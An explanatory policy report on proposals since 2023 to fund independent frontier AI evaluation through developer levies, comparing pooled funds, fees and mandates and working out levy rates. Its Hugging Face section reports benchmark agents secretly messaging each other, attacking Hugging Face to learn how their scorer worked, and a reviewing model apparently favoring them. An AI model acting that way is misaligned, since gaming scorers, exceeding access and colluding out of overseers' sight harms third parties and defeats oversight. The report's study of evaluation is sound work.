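# Proposals since 2023 to fund independent frontier AI evaluation through levies on developers

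## How frontier model testing is paid for and what a levy would change

Frontier model evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the safeguards around them, to find out what risks they pose. Laws often define these models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Testers may check whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, can break into computer networks, or hides its abilities when it detects a test. The companies that train the models, known as frontier developers, do much of this testing themselves. Outside testers need a developer's permission to access its models, and some take the developer's money. Since 2023, researchers, policy groups and legislators have proposed reducing that dependence with a levy, a compulsory charge on developers that would fund independent testing.

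### Who does the testing

OpenAI tests its own models under an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and also brings in outsiders. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes three kinds of outside work. First, some teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model. Before the release of GPT-5, such teams examined long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Several of them could read the model's reasoning traces, and those working on cybersecurity and biosafety also tried versions without the usual safeguards. Second, some outsiders review OpenAI's method instead of repeating it. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because the experiment involved retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, on infrastructure that few groups outside the large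 labs have. Third, subject experts try the model on problems from their own field and fill in surveys about how much it would help a beginner.

Few private organizations evaluate frontier models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks without supervision. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, and Apollo Research has published on scheming by OpenAI's models. The UK government tests models through its AI Security Institute, and the US government does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under voluntary agreements with the companies.

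An audit is narrower than an evaluation. It checks whether a developer's practices meet a stated standard or the developer's own published commitments, and an auditor may be able to complete it without running experiments on a model.

### Where the money comes from in 2026

Developers fund some of the outside testing of their models. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment or as credits toward the cost of using its models, though some decline it. No payment depends on the result. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, assessors must submit any publication for written approval, and both their work product and the terms of the agreement are confidential. Because the terms are confidential, outsiders cannot add up what developers spend on outside testing.

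The largest sums on record are planned spending by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years under a September 2026 promise to embed evaluators inside Anthropic. The money is for capacity, not the price of a set of tests. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), although its announcement said that funding should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the evaluator is both a contractor and a customer of the company it evaluates.

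Philanthropy pays for much of the rest. METR relies on donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, and refuses both payment from AI companies and gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that runs benchmarks, received $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. These are large amounts for nonprofits, but the evaluators compete with the developers for the same researchers. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that fundraising limits recruitment because of how much AI companies now pay.

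Donations also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, and found overlapping board members, staff who had come from AI companies, and much funding from donors in the effective altruism movement. Bak-Coleman is an open critic, and shared donors don't prove that findings are biased. But donors may hold stakes in AI companies, and they can stop giving. A levy would do more to secure funding than to remove conflicts of interest, since staff could still move between evaluators and developers.

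Public money funds the government institutes and, through them, some private work. The UK institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models.

METR takes no money from developers, but it does accept free use of their models in the form of what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units in which developers meter and bill usage. METR's founder listed this free access among the organization's conflicting incentives. An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much such access can be worth and what comes with it.

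### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in an internal software repository. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

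METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its work with OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free API credits for OpenAI's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior. OpenAI also set the dates under study, June 26 to July 13, although by its own account the agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and were still compromising its infrastructure after July 13. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation.

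METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages of raw agent reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis.

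METR needed the credits because it had about 1,300 transcripts to get through, many of them millions of tokens long, and three people could not read them in six days. It gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute between the first visit and the last. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model's readings often favored the agents whose transcripts it was given, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

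METR hardly needed a levy for the money, since $400,000 is a little over 0.5% of what it had raised in the previous six months. Extra funding might have paid for analysis by another company's model, which would have removed one concern, but only if OpenAI had allowed unpublished transcripts to be sent to a competitor's servers. Money could not have bought much of what METR depended on. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, conversations with nine of its researchers, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had at first blocked the analysis. It did not let METR query the internal research model behind most of the attack, which it said was also closed to its own researchers. A fund that pays evaluators cannot secure any of this unless its funding comes with a right of access.

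### The argument from repeat business

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes the standard case for separating payment for an evaluation from the choice of evaluator. The paper is about independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems, but the argument applies to any outside evaluator.

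A frontier developer decides whether an outside evaluation takes place, who does it, and how much to pay. All else equal, the developer prefers a mild report to a damaging one, and it can hire whichever evaluator tends to write mild ones. Evaluators can anticipate this, and they want future contracts. Over time, lenient evaluators get more work and strict ones get less, which can happen without anyone offering a bribe or knowingly writing a false sentence. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result does not remove this incentive, because lenient evaluators are still more likely to be hired again.

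Unpaid evaluators are in a similar position because they depend on developers for access, if not for income. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's rules on independence cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping current findings. METR, which took no fee, came close to conceding this in a footnote to the Hugging Face report. It wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, that it was aware its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction. It added that it stands by its substantive claims. The footnote is evidence that these concerns influenced the report's presentation, but not that its conclusions were false.

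The usual precedent is the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid government-designated agencies to rate them. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work by Scholl, recount that a bank denied a top rating by one agency could go to another. Securities built on risky subprime loans carried top ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and the ratings collapsed along with the housing market.

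The rating agencies had reputations to lose, and that did not keep their ratings sound, so an AI evaluator's reputation is not much of a guarantee either. But a rating helped to sell the product, which few AI evaluations do today. A developer that can release its model whatever the evaluator writes has less reason to look for a lenient one. It may even want to learn about problems early. OpenAI, for example, changed its retraining experiment for gpt-oss after outside reviewers criticized the method. The parallel becomes closer once a law makes outside review compulsory, because the developer then needs a reviewer's signature and still chooses the reviewer. The case for a levy in 2026 rests more on that prospect, and on the incentives, than on any known instance of an AI evaluator selling a favorable finding.

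### Levies, fees and mandates

Three different legal devices go by similar names in this debate, and all three make developers pay. They differ in where the money goes.

A levy is a compulsory charge on a class of companies, with the proceeds set aside for a stated purpose, in this case testing. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay into a pooled fund. A separately governed administrator would select the evaluators, assign them and pay them. They call the charge an "evaluation fee", but it works as a levy because the money buys testing from a third party.

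A cost-recovery fee covers a public office's cost of running a scheme. Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, for example, drug companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trial results. An AI regulator could spend such a fee on staff who read developers' filings, without commissioning any tests.

A mandate to obtain an outside review creates no fund, because the developer hires and pays the reviewer directly, an arrangement known as auditee pays. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. Auditee pays does not reduce the repeat-business problem and may make it worse, for the reason credit ratings suggest.

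Even without a levy, a regulator could choose the evaluator and make the developer pay. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority orders a "skilled person" review of a financial firm, the authority may appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm still pays. A legislature worried only about developers choosing their own evaluators could copy this arrangement without creating a pooled fund. A fund would also give evaluators a steadier income, pay for work that no single developer would order, such as repeating another evaluator's tests, and make evaluators depend less directly on the company under review for payment.

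Four questions are a better guide to what a scheme would do than its name. The first is who pays and how much, since a charge that would cover a few expert surveys would not cover many investigations on the scale of the Hugging Face one. The second is who chooses the evaluator. If the developer still does, pooling the money changes little except how it reaches the evaluator. The third is what access the scheme guarantees to models, records, staff and computing credits. METR had a good deal of each, but by invitation. The fourth is whether the scheme is a researcher's proposal, a bill, a law in force, or a voluntary promise that a company can withdraw.

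## The proposals and the bodies they would set up

Proposals for developers to fund independent testing would do so in one of three ways. An industry-run pool would hold voluntary contributions from the companies, and a nonprofit would spend them on outside evaluators. A statutory pool would also pay outside evaluators, but the law would require developers to contribute, and an administrator independent of them would run it. A public testing body would test models with its own staff and charge developers fees to cover some or all of its costs. The choice among these matters most when a company dislikes a finding and wants to stop paying.

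The early proposals focused on who should test AI models and what the tests should cover, and most left funding for later. The first detailed funding plans appeared in 2025.

### Early plans that left the money open

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits at three levels: the company that builds a model, the model before release, and the products that other firms build on it. The paper argues that audits of companies and models should be obligatory and that auditors at every level should be independent. It does not specify who the auditors should be, because the institutions for auditing AI were still taking shape and differed between countries and industries.

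Instead they listed five arrangements from other fields. The developer could pay a private firm to do the audit, as companies pay accounting firms. A government agency could do it with money from the government, the industry or both, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An industry body could operate independently on its members' fees, like the British Safety Council in workplace health and safety. A nonprofit could rely on grants and donations, as the Rainforest Alliance does when it audits forestry. An international organization could rely on funding from its member countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

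Mökander and colleagues weighed the merits of only two of the five arrangements, private auditors and a government agency. Private auditors are under constant pressure to innovate, which helps in a fast-moving field. But they need the goodwill of the companies they audit, which raises the risk of collusion. A government agency would be more independent and consistent, but it might slow down releases, and other countries might not accept its judgments. Mökander and colleagues did not discuss whether companies would have to join and fund the industry body. In all five arrangements, the organization that receives the money also carries out the audit, so the list does not include a fund that collects from developers and hires another organization to do the audit.

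Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (October 2023) came closer to that idea in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They listed six outside organizations that evaluated large-scale risks from frontier models. They worried that these groups concentrated on extreme risks and neglected others, and that letting developers pick their own evaluator would set off a race to the bottom. Their consortium would bring together developers, evaluators and governments to set standards, certify evaluators and advise regulators. It could also decide which evaluator tests which model.

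Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear" how to pay for the consortium. One option was for evaluators to charge developers for tests and pass some of the income to the consortium as dues or license fees. The consortium would never hold the money for testing, but it would control the assignments and perhaps the prices. Fixing prices could steer evaluators toward neglected risks, but might require an exception to US antitrust law. Government subsidies were another option, but a government could threaten to cut them. The group was more hopeful about the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its member states contribute in proportion to national income but have one vote each, and attempts by large contributors to gain more influence have mostly failed. The last option was a mixture of public and private money.

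The plan leaves open whether payment would be compulsory. That would depend on the consortium's legal form, which could be anything from a private market supervised by regulators to an organization created by treaty. Staff of Apollo Research and SaferAI, two organizations that work on AI risk, were among the plan's authors, and Apollo was on its list of evaluators. The plan suggests that members with a conflict of interest might have to give up their say in the consortium's decisions, which could have applied to some of its authors.

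### Public testing bodies with industry fees

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, published the first of these proposals to include compulsory payment, *Safe before sale*, in December 2023. The report drew on interviews with 20 experts to examine how far the FDA's oversight of medical devices could be a template for regulating general-purpose AI. It recommended that developers obtain approval before selling a model. Outside auditors would take part, and the regulator would have the power to examine safety evidence for itself.

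The institute called for "mandatory industry fees" and a budget that would let regulators hire third parties, to keep both the regulator and the outside evaluators independent. Developers would pay the regulator, and the regulator would pay the evaluators, which is close to a pooled fund run by the regulator. In a separate, milder recommendation on funding, the institute said only that developers above a certain threshold may meet part of the regulator's costs. The charge would be a levy only if the law reserved part of it for testing.

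The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted an AI regulator to have at least the resources of regulators in other safety-critical industries. It pointed to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with about £90 million and around 700 staff. It thought an EU agency would need considerably more.

Merlin Stein, who wrote *Safe before sale* with Connor Dunlop, later led a study of why some industries leave audits to private firms and others do not. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields from aviation and nuclear cybersecurity to radio equipment and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where a failure could badly harm outsiders, where people understood the risks poorly, where checking a company's claims was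 expensive, and where the audit involved sensitive information. They also did more in concentrated markets, since a public body can keep up with a few aircraft makers more easily than with every maker of radio devices.

By this reasoning, public bodies should run the AI tests that bear on national security or require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could take on standard benchmarks, reviews of company governance, and most security audits. Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a public body in the United States or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff. They scaled the staff of existing US regulators to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, which gave 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They acknowledge that their case studies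 describe existing arrangements but do not measure how well they work.

A body of that size needs a large and steady income, yet Stein and colleagues discuss funding in only one line. They recommend that regulators fund government AI institutes and external auditors through "a mix of public budget and industry fees". They do not say who would collect the fees or whether developers would have to pay them.

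Stein and colleagues' account of auditors' incentives is more useful to anyone designing a fund. They argue that auditors appointed by a public body also want repeat business, but have to earn it through quality. They add that this advantage is only potential, because many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest of their own, such as selling consulting services at the same time.

The FDA is a contested model for these bodies. The AI Now Institute (2024), a US research group critical of the technology industry, examined the agency's oversight of drugs as a guide for AI. It wrote that "real ethical concerns need to be raised" about relying on corporate fees to support testing and evaluation, and it called the movement of staff between regulators and industry an endemic problem. The concern about fees is stronger for frontier AI than for medicine, because a handful of developers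 would supply nearly all the testing body's income and losing any one of them would noticeably reduce it.

A compulsory fee would address part of the objection, because a developer could not withhold payment during a dispute. It could still lobby the legislature for a lower fee. The mixed funding that Stein and colleagues recommend would make the body less dependent on a few companies but would expose it to the government budget cuts that worried Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

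Some proposals for stronger public oversight would not charge developers. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the UK's AI Security Institute into an independent regulator that would license large training runs, the biggest data centers, and applications built on licensed models. The brief proposes no charge for these licenses and names no other source of money. The think tank interface's recommendations for the EU would leave taxpayers with the cost. It recommended that the AI Office and the member states build up a market of outside assessors through competitions, grants and funding, and that they explore doing more testing of their own.

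### A fund run by the industry

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) was the first of these proposals to start from the question of funding. Its precedent came from Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a name now shared by organizations that inspect vehicles and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie wanted AI companies to do something similar before a disaster happened.

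They said existing funding was brittle because many assessors were small and philanthropy was too unpredictable and limited for a growing field. As a warning, they cited the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

A proposal published in July 2025 would create an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, would convene the founding members and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. After that, the largest developers would each contribute in line with their capital spending on AI, and philanthropists could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would administer the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors.

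The nonprofit has a legal purpose as well as a political one. Competitors who pool money for a shared service can run into antitrust law, and an independent administrator helps limit their direct dealings with one another. The AI Safety Fund offered a precedent, since an outside organization, the Meridian Institute, initially managed it.

Payment would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie say that companies "should" pool their resources, but they propose no law requiring it. This is the plan's main weakness. For example, they want to punish companies that retaliate against an assessor, but a fund that depends on those companies' donations would have little power to do so. In the longer run, they look to outside pressure. Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that accept credible assessments, and liability law could make developers pay for harm. They concede that the insurance approach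 will be difficult because damage from AI could be global and affect many policyholders at once.

Two voluntary schemes outside AI testing, both described by Kalkar and colleagues, show what such a fund might achieve. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot take back money it has paid in, though the board still depends on the company for the next installment. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before any contract ends early. Under the International Accord, clothing brands pay for a joint safety program for textile workers on a sliding scale, but only brands that sign up have to contribute.

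An AI Assessment Fund could hold developers' contributions in a trust. If developers paid several years' contributions in advance, no developer could stop an investigation by withdrawing its share. Developers could still decline to renew, and one that never joined would owe nothing.

No such fund existed by late 2026. A month after the article appeared, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) published a technical report on outside assessments. The report was not a reply to Koivula and Tlaie, but it shows how the body they had in mind viewed such assessments. In the report, a developer's own staff carry out the main risk assessments, and outsiders complement them "where appropriate". That leaves much to the developer's judgment, whereas under the proposed fund the developer would at least not choose its assessor.

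### Statutory pools

Two proposals from the second half of 2026 would create the fund by law. They differ on how soon to trust private evaluators with the work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would wait to rely on private verifiers because it judges that no healthy market of them exists. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would have the government examine every covered developer itself. One set of federal staff would test the models, and a standing team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect the company's safety practices.

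The government would use private verifiers only after a designated official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, certified that enough of them were competent. ARI expects the government to need them because it doubts that federal staff could continuously examine every developer in every area of risk. The government would still do some examinations itself. Private verifiers could check whether a developer is following its safety plan, but the government would always decide whether the plan is good enough.

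At this later stage, developers would pay examination fees into a statutory pool run by the regulator, which would pass the money on to the verifiers. ARI does not say who would pay for the government's own examinations, which would be the only ones at first and might remain so. It asks for "dedicated funding" without naming a source. The whole scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

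Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) make outside evaluators central to their proposal from the start. They also give the fullest explanation of why payment should be compulsory. A company that does something risky knows more about the risk than anyone else, but it may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. They argue that because the company also profits from the product, the company should pay for checking it, rather than users or taxpayers. Under a voluntary trust like Meta's, that payment would depend on the company's goodwill.

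Their scheme needs several new organizations. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify and check the quality of their work, but would do no evaluations itself. The fund administrator, which would hire the evaluators, would sit inside this body but be governed separately, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run it. Another body, accountable to the public, would approve the fund's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check the fund's accounts every year.

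The oversight body could be a nonprofit rather than a government agency. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to shield it from changes of government and from public-sector salary caps, which would make it harder to compete with AI companies for staff. A nonprofit can collect compulsory charges if a statute gives it the power. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that supervises the auditors of US public companies, has this power and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

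In ARI's blueprint, by contrast, the regulator that accredits the verifiers also holds their money. That is simpler to set up, but it gives one office power over both a verifier's status and its income. Kalkar and colleagues give these powers to separate bodies, though the separation is perhaps less complete than they intend. Their administrator "operates under" the oversight body, and they do not say who would appoint the administrator's head. If the oversight body did, the separation might have little effect.

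The administrator would keep five accounts. The largest would presumably pay for ordinary evaluations, though the proposal doesn't specify how the money would be divided. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto that work. The reserve could fund an investigation like the one into the attack on Hugging Face, so invited investigators wouldn't have to wait for a donor. The other three accounts would cover grants for shared methods and new evaluators, public reports on the combined findings, and the cost of running the fund.

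The legal precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite for compulsory payment are weaker than they look. The PCAOB's fees pay for supervising auditors, but public companies still hire and pay their own accounting firms. Drug companies likewise run their own trials, which the FDA's fees do not cover. Both are cost-recovery fees, and they show that a law can make an industry pay for its oversight, but neither involves a fund that hires the testers.

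The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health, is a better precedent for spending the money. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry fund it jointly. One committee chooses the research and another reviews it, independently of the sponsors and of each other. However, the institute funds research and does not decide whether a particular car is safe. A compulsory fund that hires outside testers to examine the payers' products would combine features of several existing schemes, but no scheme that Kalkar and colleagues describe has all of those features.

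The four authors have a professional interest in the outcome. All belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and each also has a post at Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, two other organizations that work on AI evaluation. Two of them organize a project at Virginia State University that builds shared methods for testing AI in everyday use, which is the sort of work the fund's grants would support. The authors also want the fund to cover AI in schools and workplaces as well as frontier models, and eventually to charge companies that use AI as well as those that build it. None of this makes their argument wrong, and their rules would keep evaluators like themselves from governing the fund or voting on its awards. But it is a reason to look closely at the plan's breadth, because a fund for frontier models alone would address the same concern about repeat business.

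Potential evaluators write much of this literature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety claims. Its contributors include people from SaferAI, Epoch AI, and UL Solutions, a commercial testing company. People at SaferAI also helped write the 2023 consortium plan, and Tlaie was a fellow there when he and Koivula proposed their fund. This overlap is hard to avoid while so few people know how to test these models, but it means favorable opinions from within the field are not strong evidence that a fund would work.

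A pool would not weaken every tie between evaluators and developers, either. Kalkar and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper by Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, which describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the companies' employees. Evaluators and employees often share professional networks and ways of thinking about AI risk.

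### Sorting the proposals

Only three of the plans fit one of the three forms without qualification, and two of those say little about the fee.

| Proposal | Who would hold the money | Must developers pay? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mökander and colleagues | The auditing body, under any of five options | Not settled | None chosen |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Not settled | Not settled | None chosen |
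| Ada Lovelace Institute | The regulator, which could hire outside evaluators | Yes in principle | Public testing body |
| Stein and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Public testing body, with private auditors |
| ControlAI | Not stated | No charge proposed | Public regulator without a fee |
| Koivula and Tlaie | An independent nonprofit | No | Industry-run pool |
| ARI | The regulator | Yes, once private verifiers take part | Public testing body, then statutory pool |
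| Kalkar and colleagues | A separately governed administrator | Yes | Statutory pool |

The forms also differ in how soon they could start. Developers could start an industry-run pool within months, because it needs only willing companies and a nonprofit to manage it. The public institutes in Britain and the United States already have staff and some experience with frontier models, but they work under voluntary agreements, and none of these proposals works out a fee to fund them. A statutory pool like the one Kalkar and colleagues describe needs a law, an oversight body, an administrator and a supply of certified evaluators, and most of these do not yet exist. It would also conflict with current US policy. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Trump administration and the leading developers have endorsed a "voluntary accord" under which companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

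## Who would be charged and how much

Koivula and Tlaie's proposal for a voluntary fund is the only plan to pay for outside testing of frontier models that includes a rate. They suggest, as an example, that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, which for AI companies are mostly chips, servers and data centers. Kalkar and colleagues, who want a compulsory fund, describe what a fee should take into account but don't set a figure.

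A fund could instead fix its budget first and divide it among developers, charge each developer for the testing its models require, or charge by company size. Legislators and researchers have also proposed charges on computing power, chips, data and tokens, mostly for purposes other than testing. Depending on how the levy is calculated, a developer that rents its computers could owe about $1 million or $33 million toward the same $100 million budget.

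### A share of capital spending

Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025 that 0.05% of capital spending would come to about $10 million to $50 million, because the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. That range is for one company, so the fund would receive the sum of several such payments.

The largest companies now plan to spend far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the plans of four of them as of October 2026.

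| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | 0.05% of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $97.5–102.5 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $67.5–72.5 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

Companies revise these plans during the year. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion. It raised the lower end to $135 billion in October, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a wider count of up to $828 billion in 2026 spending by five technology companies, and 0.05% of that is $414 million.

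The $370 million figure for the four companies in the table is an upper bound, because the rate applies only to spending on general-purpose AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, AWS. If only AWS counted, and its share stayed the same all year, Amazon would owe about $71 million instead of $110 million. Even that is too high, since AWS also runs websites and stores files for customers who don't use AI. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its spending supports its investments in AI, but AI is a broader category than general-purpose models. The published plans do not list spending on general-purpose AI separately, so a fund would have to accept each company's estimate or pay someone to check it.

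Koivula and Tlaie chose this basis so that the fund would grow automatically with AI development, but it wouldn't grow in step with the need for testing. In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion, which implies a fund of about $320 million. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, which would bring in $500 million. Building twice as many data centers doesn't produce twice as many models to test. The income could also fall for reasons unrelated to risk. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, which alone would have reduced the fund by $2.5 million. A slump in construction would reduce it far more, while the models already released would still need testing.

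Koivula and Tlaie check the size of the charge only by comparing it with financial audit fees. They say $10 million to $50 million is in the same range as the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. By 2026, each of the four companies would pay more than $50 million at the proposed rate if all its capital spending counted. Lowering the largest charge, Amazon's, to $50 million would require a rate of about 0.023%, which would raise at most $168 million from the four companies combined.

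The companies could afford either rate. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62.4 billion over the year to September 2026. That was 70% less than a year earlier, and three of the four had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Even so, $370 million would be only 0.6% of the year's total.

### Developers that rent their computers

A charge on capital spending would collect little from frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. Rent is usually an operating cost, so it does not count toward the tenant's capital spending. If Amazon built a data center and rented it to Anthropic, Amazon would report the construction cost and owe the charge. Amazon might recover the money through the rent, but Anthropic would pay nothing directly into the fund for testing its models.

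Charging data center owners instead of the developers who rent from them does not fit Kalkar and colleagues' argument that developers should pay because they create the risks and know most about them. An owner may know very little about what a tenant is training. This might not matter if the only aim were to raise money. It is also unclear whether the owner's spending would count as "related to general-purpose AI development" under Koivula and Tlaie's rate. If it did not, nobody would pay the levy on rented capacity. But if the fund charged the owner on construction and the tenant on rent, it would charge for the same data center twice.

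Companies that do build data centers can also own only part of them. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected total cost of $41 billion, and will lease the facilities from 2028 and 2029. At a rate of 0.05%, Meta would owe $20.5 million on the construction if it built them alone, but $4.1 million on its 20% share. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even that share will appear in Meta's reported capital spending. Some of the later rent might count, because Meta's figure includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. The saving is too small to be the reason for such a deal, but two companies using the same amount of computing power could still owe very different sums.

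### Counting development costs instead

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a definition that would close much of this gap, although the bill's sponsors wrote it for a different purpose. The bill would place safety duties on large AI developers, which it identifies by their revenue and their "AI-related development expenditures". These expenditures are all amounts that a company pays or incurs for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether its accountants treat them as running costs or as investments. They would include the cost of renting or buying a cluster of chips to train a model, and presumably researchers' salaries.

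The bill defines two size classes by revenue and development expenditures over the previous 36 months, including those of a company's affiliates. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development expenditures. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in expenditures.

A levy could use the same definition as its base, but would probably need a higher rate than 0.05%. A developer that had just reached the $10 billion threshold would have spent an average of $3.3 billion a year, and 0.05% of that is about $1.7 million. A rate of 0.3% would charge that developer $10 million, the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's range. The base is narrower than capital spending in one important way, because the definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers.

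The definition would need some changes before a fund could use it for billing. It covers all AI, so work on a system that ranks advertisements would count alongside work on a frontier model. It also includes security and evaluation, so a developer that did more of its own testing would owe more. At a rate of 0.3%, an extra $100 million of internal testing would add only $300,000 to the levy, but a legislature could easily exempt that spending. The bill also assesses a company's size on the first day of every month, whereas a fund would work better with a list of payers set once a year.

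The revenue test leaves a more serious gap, because a company that spent $20 billion on development over three years but had only $40 million in revenue would fall outside both classes. A well-funded laboratory with almost nothing on sale could therefore train a dangerous model without paying. A levy could avoid this by charging on development costs alone.

Capital spending has the practical advantage that listed companies already report it every quarter. If the levy were based on AI development costs instead, companies would have to calculate those costs specially, including the development share of any data center that both trains models and serves customers. The fund would then need the power to inspect their accounts. This would add administrative costs, though probably modest ones compared with the cost of testing.

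### Dividing a fixed budget

If the levy is a percentage of companies' spending, that spending determines how much testing the fund can buy. The alternative is to decide how much testing is needed, set a budget and divide it among the developers. Kalkar and colleagues lean towards this approach, since they would set fees to cover the cost of evaluation.

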